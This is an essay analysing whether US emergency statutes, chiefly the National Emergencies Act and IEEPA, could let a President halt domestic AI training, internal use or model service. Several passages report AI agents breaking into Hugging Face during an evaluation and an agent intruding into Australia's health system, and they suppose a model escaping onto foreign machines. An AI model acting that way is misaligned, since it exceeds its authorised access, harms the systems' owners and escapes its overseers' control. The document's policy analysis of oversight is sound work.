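# Using existing US emergency statutes to halt domestic AI development

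## What a halt order would have to do, and why it needs a statute

A halt order is a binding government order to an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to stop a training run, the use of a model, or both. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. Congress has not passed a law written to give the President this power. In October 2026 the United States still had no single comprehensive federal law on the use, development or deployment of AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

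A President who wanted to stop an American developer would therefore have to rely on laws Congress wrote for other emergencies. There are three main candidates. The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring, renewing and ending a national emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest during such an emergency. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President war and emergency powers over communications.

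Halting AI development became a practical question in 2026. In July, many AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the incident as the most notable of a wave of autonomous breaches, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also points to recent incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Some developers then chose to pause work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote the same month that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its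 latest models. The companies announced these pauses as their own decisions and remained free to decide when to resume.

### Four separate orders

"Stopping AI development" can mean four different things, and an order that achieves one of them may leave the others untouched.

An order to stop a training run would make the company end one very long job on its compute cluster, the linked chips in one or more data centres. During the run, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers it learns, and engineers save copies of the weights so that they don't lose all progress if hardware fails. Those copies would survive a halt, so the engineers could resume from the latest one when the order lapsed, and a partly trained model may already be capable enough to use. Officials would also have to decide whether the order covers smaller runs, further training of finished models, and runs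 on machines the company rents elsewhere.

Developers also run their models internally to write code, do research and test models before release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so cutting off customers would not have prevented the attack. An order to stop internal use would be harder to check than an order to close a public service. The same chips can serve staff, customers and training runs, so inspectors would need the company's logs.

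Securing the weights requires the company to take active steps, not just stop work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and the weights are files that a person with the right access can copy. A useful order would require the company to account for every copy, restrict access to them and block transfers. It might also forbid deletion, if the government wanted to examine the model later. Timing matters more for the weights than for the other parts of the order, because the government can still stop a training run a day late but may never recover a copy that has left the company's control.

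The most visible measure is an order to stop serving customers. The company switches off the website, the app and the interface that other firms' software uses to reach the model, and anyone can see within minutes whether it has complied. This measure also most resembles ordinary trade regulation, because the company is selling a service. A training run or an internal test may not involve any exchange with another party, which matters a great deal under statutes that regulate transactions.

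### An example developer

The legal position depends on who owns the assets involved and where they are, so one company serves as the example throughout. It is a Delaware company that trains its models in two Texas data centres, linked by fibre so that they can work as a single compute cluster. A foreign government's investment fund owns a minority of its shares. Some of its staff are foreign nationals, and it has customers in the United States and abroad. Its chips are made in Taiwan. It owns most of them and leases the rest from a foreign-owned firm.

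The company is American and its machines are in the United States, but it has foreign connections at almost every level, and these matter more for some of the four orders than for others. Stopping a training run affects the leased chips and the firm that owns them. An order against internal use, or one to secure the weights, affects foreign employees who work with the model. Cutting off a customer ends a dealing with a foreigner if the customer is in Germany but not if it is in Ohio, unless the foreign fund's shareholding is enough to make the whole business count as foreign. IEEPA requires a foreign nexus, meaning a foreign source for the threat and a foreign interest in the property, so how much of the company a President could reach under it depends on these details. The fibre link matters for section 706, which concerns communications.

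### Why the President needs a statute

An American President has no general power to command private companies. The leading authority is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court's 1952 decision on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. That April, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's mills and keep them running, a few hours before a nationwide steelworkers' strike was due to begin. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Court ruled against the President six to three, and the opinions of Justices Black and Jackson matter most here.

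Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither. No statute authorised the seizure, expressly or by implication. Two laws let the President take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed such seizures in labour disputes.

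Black held that the President's constitutional power as Commander in Chief did not extend beyond the theatre of war to factories at home. He read the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed as ruling out a power to make them. Truman's order was written like a statute. It gave reasons for a policy, set the policy out as rules and empowered an official to issue more rules. Black held that only Congress could authorize this, even if earlier Presidents had acted without it.

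Justice Robert Jackson joined that opinion and added his own scheme, which sorts presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* ranks it as the gold standard for analysing executive power. When Congress has authorised an act, expressly or by implication, the President's authority is at its maximum, and a challenger carries a heavy burden. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President can rely only on his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. When the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by holding that Congress may not legislate on the matter.

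Justice Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", because Congress had already adopted three statutory policies on taking private property and Truman had followed none of them.

### A halt order with no statute behind it

The government would stress that a halt order, unlike the 1952 steel seizure, would not have officials take over anyone's facilities, but this probably helps it little. The steel mills were to keep producing under their own company presidents, whereas a halted developer would have idle chips and perhaps no sales. Beyond the seizure itself, Black objected to the President setting policy by decree and having officials carry it out, which a halt order without a statute would also do.

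Where such an order falls in Jackson's scheme depends on how one reads related laws. The argument for placing it in the zone of twilight is that no federal statute deals with halting AI development, and that bills Congress has failed to pass are weaker evidence of its will than an amendment it rejected.

Congress has legislated at length on emergencies and has attached conditions to the powers it grants. IEEPA requires a foreign nexus and contains exemptions. The Defense Production Act gives the President broad authority to direct private industry in the name of national defence, though Lawfare observed that its core powers, designed for steel mills and tank factories, fit awkwardly onto a dispute about AI safeguards. A President whose facts did not satisfy IEEPA, and who issued the same order on his own authority, would be in much the same legal position as Truman in *Youngstown Sheet &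 Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Justice Harold Burton wrote in that case that Congress had foreseen an emergency like the steel crisis and had provided at least two procedures for it. For the same reason, a court would probably place a halt order of any length at the lowest ebb of presidential power.

The government's best opening rests on what some of the justices left undecided. According to the legal reference entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, Justice Burton withheld judgment on the President's power in the face of an "imminent invasion or threatened attack", and Justice Tom Clark accepted that the Constitution gives the President extensive authority in a grave and imperative national emergency. Together with the three dissenters, five of the nine justices had not ruled out presidential action without a statute in a crisis worse than a steel strike. If a model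 were attacking power grids, a President could use this to defend an order to switch it off for hours or days. The argument would be much weaker for stopping a months-long training run because of what the finished model might do, since Congress would have time to act. Clark voted against Truman because Congress had laid down procedures for such a crisis and the President had not followed them.

The present administration might still make the argument. Writing about the executive orders of President Trump's first week back in office, Just Security noted repeated claims that the Constitution directly empowered him to act without authorisation from Congress and contrary to statute. Faced with that kind of claim in 1952, Jackson suspected that the framers had feared emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He pointed to a safer method already in use, in which Congress grants extraordinary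 powers in advance and they lie dormant until a war or a proclaimed emergency. In 1939 the Attorney General had counted ninety-nine such grants. People could at least read in the statute what the President might do to them. IEEPA and section 706 are dormant powers of this kind.

### What the executive did in 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on frontier AI (the most capable models), *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cites no particular statute as the source of its authority. It opens with the usual general appeal to the Constitution and the laws of the United States. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed signing a similar order out of concern that it could weaken America's technological lead, Fortune (2026) reported. The final order allows the government up to 30 days to review a model before release, down from up to 90 in the earlier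 draft.

The review begins with a classified National Security Agency (NSA) test of a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The NSA's director then decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this as a significant institutional structure, even though it is voluntary. But the process applies to developers that choose to take part, leads up to a release, and gives the government no power to stop a training run or internal use. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that if officials object to a release, the developer can apparently go ahead anyway, though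 it might face legal and financial retaliation. More than a month after the deadline for designing the framework, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the White House to publish it.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This disclaims power under the order itself but does not forbid the President to use a power he holds under another law. Section 5 preserves each department's existing legal authority. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

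Heath argued in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that Trump could not lawfully have made the June review compulsory without invoking an existing statute or obtaining a new one, and that the courts would have "immediately frustrated" an attempt without plausible statutory backing. He thought even a Supreme Court majority friendly to the President would not rush to approve a new regulatory process for a huge industry with no arguable legal basis. *Youngstown* supports him on the law but less well on speed, since the steel seizure lasted from April until June. His prediction also concerns an order with no plausible statute behind it, whereas a President who cited IEEPA would at least have a statutory argument to make.

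The administration's next step, on 29 September, was again voluntary. Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised four layers of control:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems
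- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord covers more than the June framework, because the controls apply during training as well as before release, but each company's board still decides whether to stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". It could gain some legal weight indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. That might help someone who sues a developer after an accident, but it would not give an official the authority to shut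 down a cluster beforehand.

Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. None of these milestones requires a company to stop a training run or switch off a model.

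## Declaring a national emergency: what the National Emergencies Act does and does not do

Most of the US President's emergency powers still come from Congress, through grants of the kind Jackson described. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, contrasts this with countries whose constitutions let a head of state suspend rights by declaring an emergency.

### From proclamation to renewal

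The NEA's procedure (50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651) begins when the President declares a national emergency by proclamation. He sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He needs nobody's consent, and there is no waiting period.

The proclamation does not activate any emergency power by itself. The President must first specify the provisions of law under which he or his officers will act, either in the proclamation or in a later executive order, which he must also publish and send to Congress. George W. Bush's proclamation of 14 September 2001, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, named nine sections of law, six on the armed forces and three on the Coast Guard. Because a President can specify more statutes over time, he could invoke IEEPA first in an AI emergency and add section 706 a week later if government lawyers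 found IEEPA too narrow.

During a declared emergency, the President and the agencies must keep a file of their significant orders and rules and promptly send copies to Congress. The President must also report what the government spent under the declaration in each six-month period. These reports would reveal little about a halt order, because idle chips and lost sales would cost the company far more than they cost the Treasury.

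An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice continuing it in the preceding 90 days and sends the notice to Congress. He doesn't have to prove anything. President Biden's 2023 notice extending the 2001 emergency justified the extension in one sentence, which said that the terrorist threat continued. Many emergencies last for decades because they are renewed this way. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counted 51 active emergencies on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest, concerning Iran, is 47 years old.

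The President can also end an emergency at any time by proclamation. The emergency powers then end, but people remain liable for penalties they have already incurred. A developer that defied a valid halt order during the emergency could still be punished afterward.

### Ending an emergency against the President's wishes

The 1976 Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass by simple majority and the President does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes of this kind. It held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights and duties unless both chambers pass a measure and present it to the President. In 1985, Congress amended the termination procedure to require a joint resolution, which goes to the President like any bill. If he vetoes it, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each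 chamber to override him.

In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko points out that Congress gave up its veto in this way without taking back the powers it had delegated. Weitzman (2021) argues that the original procedure was constitutional under a more flexible reading of *Chadha*, but admits that this reading is revisionist. A Congress trying to stop a President quickly could hardly count on it.

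After President Trump declared an emergency in February 2019 to pay for a border wall, Congress failed to reach the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto. According to the Cato Institute, the House voted 248 to 181 and the Senate 53 to 36 to end the emergency, which was 38 and 7 votes short. Simple majorities are enough if the President does not veto. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 with a one-sentence law.

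Even if Congress had the votes to end an emergency, it might act too slowly to help a halted company. A committee has 15 days to report a termination resolution, and its chamber then has three days to vote. The other chamber gets the same time, for a total of 36 days if the two agree on the text, and either chamber can vote to give itself longer. The Act also requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* says this suggests a vote in every six-month period, but notes that practice has been different.

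### No definition, and no power over companies

The Act lets the President declare an emergency for the purposes of any statute that grants special powers during one, but it does not define "emergency" or set any test of severity, suddenness or cause. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela, and a senior aide then said that the United States did not believe Venezuela threatened its national security (Miller Center, *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*). After the attack on Hugging Face, a President could easily write a more convincing proclamation about AI.

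The National Emergencies Act does not require the powers a President uses to relate to the emergency he declared. In a 2018 essay excerpted by Hot Air (2018), Goitein gave the example of a President who declares an emergency over a crop blight and then activates a law for requisitioning privately owned ships. Any such requirement has to come from the statute that grants the power, as in the case of IEEPA, which requires a foreign threat.

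The Act gives the President no power over a private company. If he declared frontier AI development a national emergency and cited only the NEA, the example developer could legally continue training in Texas. An official who ordered it to stop would lack the authority to do so, just as Truman's Secretary of Commerce lacked the authority to seize the steel mills. The company's legal position would change only when the President named a second statute, and only to the extent that statute allowed.

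### The powers a declaration unlocks

The Brennan Center has identified 137 statutory powers that may become available when the President declares a national emergency, and another 13 that require a declaration by Congress. Its 2018 count of the presidential powers was 123. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* calls such delegations standby powers. Many have their own conditions, so the total overstates what any one declaration would allow.

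Most of the powers in the inventory have nothing to do with AI, such as those over the composition of the armed forces, agricultural exports and public contracts. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell* cites one that lets the Secretary of the Army waive dental charges for reservists. Powers over transport are slightly more relevant, because the developer's chips come from Taiwan. Requisitioning ships might delay its next delivery, but would not affect the chips already running in Texas.

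Two of the powers that most alarm the Brennan Center, taking over domestic communications and seizing Americans' bank accounts, could be used directly against an AI developer. The first comes from section 706, one part of which, Pacific Legal Foundation notes, allows a President to shut down radio stations after making a few additional findings. The second comes from IEEPA. A developer with frozen accounts could not pay its staff, its electricity bill or the firm that leases it chips, so it might have to stop training even if no order mentioned the training run.

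IEEPA and section 706 are the two emergency powers worth testing because they apply directly to private parties and cover broad classes of activity. Most of the others deal with the government's own forces, money and contracts, or with a single type of asset such as ships. Presidents already use IEEPA to act on domestic infrastructure. In May 2020 Trump invoked it in declaring an emergency over the electricity grid, after finding that foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in the system. An order under IEEPA to halt AI development would also have to be based on a foreign threat.

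### Senator Sanders's declaration

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". He spoke of job losses, privacy, children's emotional well-being and the stability of democracy, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. He also cited a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's health care system. He was most concerned about what advanced AI might do to the future of the human race.

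Senator Bernie Sanders's speech calling AI a national emergency did not change any law. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that only the President can declare a national emergency under the NEA. The speech also did not activate the 13 powers that depend on a declaration by Congress, because one senator cannot make that declaration alone and no vote followed. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI had been in committee since September.

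If Trump had issued the same speech as a proclamation, it would have satisfied the NEA, which does not require any particular kind of danger. He would still have had to name a statute to act under, and most of the harms on Sanders's list arise within the United States, so they fit IEEPA poorly. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the agenda from January, but the NEA gives Congress no way to make a President declare an emergency.

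### What courts will review

A developer that sued over a halt order could argue that there was no emergency, but a court would have little basis for judging that claim, because the Act does not define "national emergency" and has no section on judicial review. Chachko describes a long history of courts deferring to Presidents on whether emergency measures were necessary.

Judges have become much less deferential about what Presidents do after declaring an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The question was whether the words "regulate" and "importation" covered a tax on imports, so the Court could rule against Trump without deciding whether an emergency existed. In the border wall litigation, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Trump had exceeded his power to move military money, and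 the Supreme Court never ruled on the merits because Biden stopped the project. The judgement on the emergency itself came from Biden, whose proclamation of 20 January 2021 called the declaration "unwarranted" and ended it.

Chachko links the change to the kind of emergency that Presidents now declare. Before 2010, almost all declarations dealt with traditional foreign affairs. In the past fifteen years, sixteen have dealt wholly or partly with domestic matters such as supply chains and immigration, thirteen of them in the past five years. These declarations affect American companies that can afford long lawsuits and can raise constitutional arguments unavailable to most foreign targets of sanctions. The example developer is such a company, and its lawyers would probably leave the declaration unchallenged and argue that the statute the President named does not cover a training run.

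Chachko also proposes a rule of interpretation that she calls authority-matching. When a President puts a broad emergency statute to a new use, a court would ask whether Congress has already passed a narrower law on the subject. If it has, the court would presume that he must use that law. Tariffs fail this test because Congress has written several tariff laws with their own caps and procedures. A halt order might do better, since no statute deals with stopping AI development and Chachko would leave emergency powers available where Congress has not legislated. The developer would reply that Congress has legislated on nearby subjects, including export controls and defence production, and the outcome could depend on how broadly the court defined the subject.

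### Making emergencies expire

Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring one of the tariff cases, wants Congress to restore the check it lost after *Chadha*. His *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) argues that Presidents have tried to turn powers meant for extraordinary crises into unlimited authority. EconoTimes reported that he and the legal scholar Joshua Braver propose that a declaration should expire after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, unless Congress passes a law to continue it. Their forthcoming chapter on emergency powers also calls for "strong, nondeferential judicial review", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver &amp; Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

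The Brennan Center would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* reported that bills before Congress in 2022 would do the same, with support from senators as far apart as the Republican Mike Lee and Sanders. In June 2023 Lee introduced another bill, S. 1912, to require congressional approval of emergency declarations, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal supported it. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, and the April 2026 edition of the Code still contains the 1985 procedure. If Congress does nothing, an emergency currently continues as long as the President renews it, whereas under the proposals it would end.

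The argument against the reformers is that some crises move too fast for Congress and take forms nobody foresaw. Chachko favours tighter limits but accepts that Congress makes emergency statutes broad and vague on purpose, because it cannot predict exactly what they will have to cover. An attack by AI agents, for example, could spread in hours and use methods no legislator had heard of.

The need for speed is an argument for presidential discretion at the start of a crisis, and the reform proposals preserve that discretion. Under Somin's version, a President could still declare an emergency immediately and use the powers in the named statute for at least ten days. That would be long enough to switch off a model that was attacking other systems, but a developer ordered to stop a training run could resume it when the order expired, unless Congress had voted to keep the halt in place. Chachko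 doubts that a polarised Congress will manage even to reform the emergency laws. If she is right, a well-founded halt could lapse because the two chambers failed to agree in time.

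## IEEPA's foreign-threat and foreign-property requirements

Presidents have used IEEPA more than any other emergency statute. It was the sole or main authority in 65 of 71 emergencies under the NEA, according to the Institute for Law & AI's July 2024 memorandum, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. But its foreign requirements restrict its domestic use. A halt order would have to address a threat with a foreign source and apply to property in which there is a foreign interest.

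### The wording of sections 1701 and 1702

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) reprints IEEPA in *International Emergency Economic Powers*. Section 1701 lets the President act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy only if the threat's source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The President must first declare a national emergency over that threat. The powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose" than dealing with that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.

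Section 1703 requires the President to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to immediately send it a report explaining why he believes the threat comes from abroad. He would therefore have to commit to a theory of the danger in writing, which could matter in court.

Section 1702(a)(1)(B) contains the power most useful for a halt. It lets the President regulate, compel or prohibit almost anything a person can do with "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", including holding, using, transferring, importing or exporting it. He may also block such property, so that nobody may use, move or deal in it without a licence. Because the section covers "holding" and "use", IEEPA is not confined to trade, and a training run could count as a use of property even if it involves no exchange with anyone. The power to "direct and compel" could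 support an order to take active steps, such as locking up model weights.

The government would have only a weak argument that the closing words of the same paragraph, "or with respect to any property", remove the need for a foreign interest. The same words close the paragraph on banking and currency, where they only describe which people and things fall under American jurisdiction. When American charities challenged freezes of their assets under IEEPA, two appeals courts asked whether a foreigner had an interest in those assets. The courts would not have needed to ask if the closing words removed that requirement.

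Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before adjustment for inflation. A person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. A company that obeys in good faith cannot be held liable for complying, so customers could not recover damages for a service it switched off under the order. IEEPA does not let the President take ownership of an American developer's assets, because it allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners who took part.

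### Which AI dangers come from abroad

A proclamation about foreign theft of model weights would satisfy section 1701 most easily. The thief would be a foreign intelligence service or an overseas gang, so the threat would have a foreign source even if the weights were stored in the United States. Deciding what the President could then order is harder. Restricting access to the weights would clearly address theft. Stopping a training run would only prevent theft of the finished model, and the company would still have to guard the partly trained copies. Cutting off American customers would do little to prevent theft, unless the government feared that foreign rivals were using American accounts to copy the model's abilities from its answers.

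Foreign misuse, in which criminals or soldiers abroad use an American model to attack American targets, also fits reasonably well. In April 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity by people wholly or substantially outside the United States. A later order relied on that emergency to require American cloud providers to check who their foreign customers were, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Screening foreign users or cutting them off would suit this threat. A complete shutdown might also be justified if attackers were hiding behind American accounts and the company could not tell them apart from real American users. A halt to training would be harder to defend, because it would rest on what foreigners might do with an unfinished model.

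Loss of control of a model built in the United States fits IEEPA's foreign-threat requirement worst. If an American company trains a model in Texas and the model acts against its operators' wishes, no foreigner need be involved. The attack on Hugging Face would be poor evidence of a foreign threat, because the agents were probably OpenAI's own.

The government could point to foreign elements, such as Taiwanese chips, foreign engineers, or competition with China that pushes American companies to hurry. These may contribute to the danger, but it is a stretch to call them its source. Harm to people abroad would not help either, since section 1701 depends on where a threat comes from. The government would have a stronger case if a model had already escaped and was attacking from rented machines in several countries. Even then, an order to stop training the next model in Texas would arguably address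 a different threat and need its own declaration.

A President worried about loss of control would therefore be tempted to declare an emergency over theft or misuse and use it to stop training. Courts might let the declaration stand. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals has said that judges owe the executive "unique deference" on whether an unusual and extraordinary threat exists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025). Judges might defer less on whether the threat came from abroad, because that question is more concrete than how serious the threat was.

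The measures a president takes in response to an emergency are easier to challenge than the declaration itself. The leading precedent is *United States v. Yoshida International*, a 1975 appeals court decision on President Nixon's temporary 10 per cent import surcharge. Nixon's lawyers relied on a predecessor of IEEPA with the same wording on imports. The court would not normally review the declaration of an emergency, but it required the President's measures to bear "a reasonable relation" to it. The court upheld the surcharge because it directly affected the balance-of-payments deficit, which was the reason Nixon had declared the emergency.

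A developer could use this test against an order whose stated purpose was to prevent theft but whose effect was to stop training. An importer that sued over Trump's tariffs in April 2025 cited his other public statements as evidence of a different purpose. A developer could do the same with a President's speeches about runaway AI. The government would reply that courts may not review a choice that Congress leaves to the President's discretion. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling did not settle this dispute.

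### How little can count as an interest

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush declared an emergency over terrorism and allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of people and groups that supported it. In December the Treasury froze all the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad. The charity argued that IEEPA could not apply because an American corporation owns its own property, so no foreigner has an interest in it.

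Judge Frank Easterbrook rejected this argument in *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002), writing for the Seventh Circuit. He agreed that the charity was American, although two of its three directors were foreign nationals, because the nationality of directors or shareholders does not change a company's citizenship. But he held that foreigners can have an interest in property under IEEPA by benefiting from it, even if an American company holds legal title. Otherwise, he reasoned, al Qaeda could protect its money by putting it into a Delaware corporation. Global Relief's funds met this test because the charity spent them abroad for the benefit of non-citizens. Easterbrook added that a foreign beneficial interest does not automatically justify a freeze, and that the Treasury still had to show that the charity supported terrorism. Judge Cudahy, also on the panel, agreed with the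 result but warned that the idea of an interest could become "tenuous" in some cases.

The D.C. Circuit went further six months later in *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft* (2003). The Treasury had frozen a Texas charity's assets over its links with Hamas, and the charity argued that IEEPA covered only interests a court would enforce. Judge David Sentelle answered that the phrase "any interest" sets no limit, and he accepted the Treasury's definition, "an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". Hamas officials had given the charity money and it had raised funds for them, so under that definition Hamas had an interest in its assets.

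Under that definition, the foreign fund's minority stake in the example developer might give it an indirect interest in everything the company owns. The company would cite *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision, in response. Two chemical companies had claimed the legal protections of a foreign state, arguing that Israel had owned them through a chain of other companies. The Court rejected the claim because shareholders own shares in a corporation, not the corporation's assets, so Israel had never owned the companies at the bottom of the chain.

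*Dole Food* does not settle the matter, because it concerned a statute that required ownership, whereas IEEPA requires only an interest. A shareholder does not own the company's chips but does have a claim to dividends and to a share of what remains if the company closes. The Treasury could call that an indirect interest, and Sentelle took his broad view two months after *Dole Food*. But almost every large American company has some foreign shareholders, so the requirement would exclude hardly anything if a few Canadian-owned shares were enough. Judges usually avoid reading a condition in a way that makes it meaningless. The government also had stronger facts in the charity cases, because the organisations' money was meant for the foreigners, while a minority investor has only a claim to part of the profits.

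Treasury practice also favours the company. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, in its current form since 2014, a freeze on one or more owners automatically extends to a company if together they hold at least half of it, directly or indirectly. The rule applies only to owners already under sanctions, and it does not stop the President from issuing a wider order. Still, a minority stake is not normally enough to freeze a company's property, even when the shareholder is an enemy of the United States. A court would want to know why an unsanctioned investor's stake should have a greater effect.

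### The example developer's foreign links

The President could freeze the fund's shares, so that the fund could not sell them, vote them or collect dividends, and could forbid the company to accept more money from the fund. If that left the company short of cash, it might eventually have to slow down, but the training run would continue in the meantime.

IEEPA gives the government very little power over chips the company has already bought. The chips were made in Taiwan, but foreign manufacture does not give a foreigner an interest in them, and they are ordinary American property once the company has paid and taken title. However, a foreign seller may still own the next shipment when it reaches the border, and IEEPA expressly mentions importation. The President could block the delivery, which would limit future training runs.

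Foreign employees have interests in their wages and share options, and perhaps in their employment contracts, since the Treasury's regulations define property to include contracts. They do not own the weights or chips they work with, and access alone does not normally give them an interest in either. IEEPA might therefore support an order that stopped foreign nationals from working on a model, but their American colleagues could continue.

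The government has a much clearer case when the customers are abroad. A German customer, for example, has a contract with the developer and sends it money, and the contract and the money are both property in which a foreign national has an interest. Leaving aside IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, the President could forbid the service or allow it only on conditions. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that he could require American developers to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad. This would be a partial licensing system and would give the government some influence over a model that the company also sold at home.

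The government might try to extend the customers' interest to the model itself. A German bank that has paid for its own customised copy may well have an interest in that copy's weights. An ordinary subscriber has a right to receive answers, which falls short of an interest in the weights that produce them. If a court accepted a subscription as a sufficient interest, one foreign subscriber would bring the whole model within IEEPA. The objection to bringing a whole company within IEEPA because of a few foreign shares would apply here too.

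### Could the President forbid the use of the leased chips?

The leased chips give the government its best basis for stopping the training run. The leasing firm owns them, and the example developer uses them throughout the run. If the leasing firm is a foreign company, its interest in the chips is obvious. If it is a wholly owned American subsidiary of a foreign parent, the government would have to argue that the parent has an indirect interest, but that argument is much stronger for a full owner than for a minority shareholder. Section 1702 lets the President prohibit the "use" of such property by anyone under American jurisdiction, and its wording does not require a payment or a transfer.

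An order under this power would probably interrupt the run without ending it. The chips in a cluster work in step, so removing some of them without warning would usually stop the whole computation. Engineers could then reload the latest saved copy of the model and continue on the chips the company owns. If the leased chips provided a fifth of the computing power, the remaining work would take about a quarter longer, assuming the smaller cluster ran just as efficiently.

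To stop the run completely, the government would have to argue that the foreign interest in the leased chips extends to the whole cluster. It could say that the two sets of chips form one machine, that each holds part of the model during training, and that a ban on only the leased chips would achieve nothing. But IEEPA gives power over property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the leasing firm does not gain an interest in the neighbouring racks because its chips are connected to them.

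The order must also deal with the declared threat, which could be a problem if the foreigner with an interest in the property is not the source of that threat. IEEPA's wording does not require them to be the source, so on paper a President could declare an emergency over Chinese theft and then ban chips leased from a Dutch firm. But removing Dutch-owned chips from a Texas data centre does not obviously protect anything from Chinese spies. The government did not have this difficulty in the charity cases, because it said that the foreigners who benefited from the property were also the danger.

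### Freezing an American organisation

A freeze on all the developer's property would be far more powerful than a ban on individual assets. The company would need a Treasury licence even to use its own data centres. The Treasury would probably impose the freeze by putting the company on a sanctions list, as it did with the charities. Bush's 2001 order covered anyone who gave terrorists "financial, material, or technological support", and a new order could use similar words for companies whose models foreign attackers had used. The government would still need a foreign interest in the company's assets. An attacker who had only bought a subscription would have a much weaker connection to those assets than Hamas had to Holy Land's funds.

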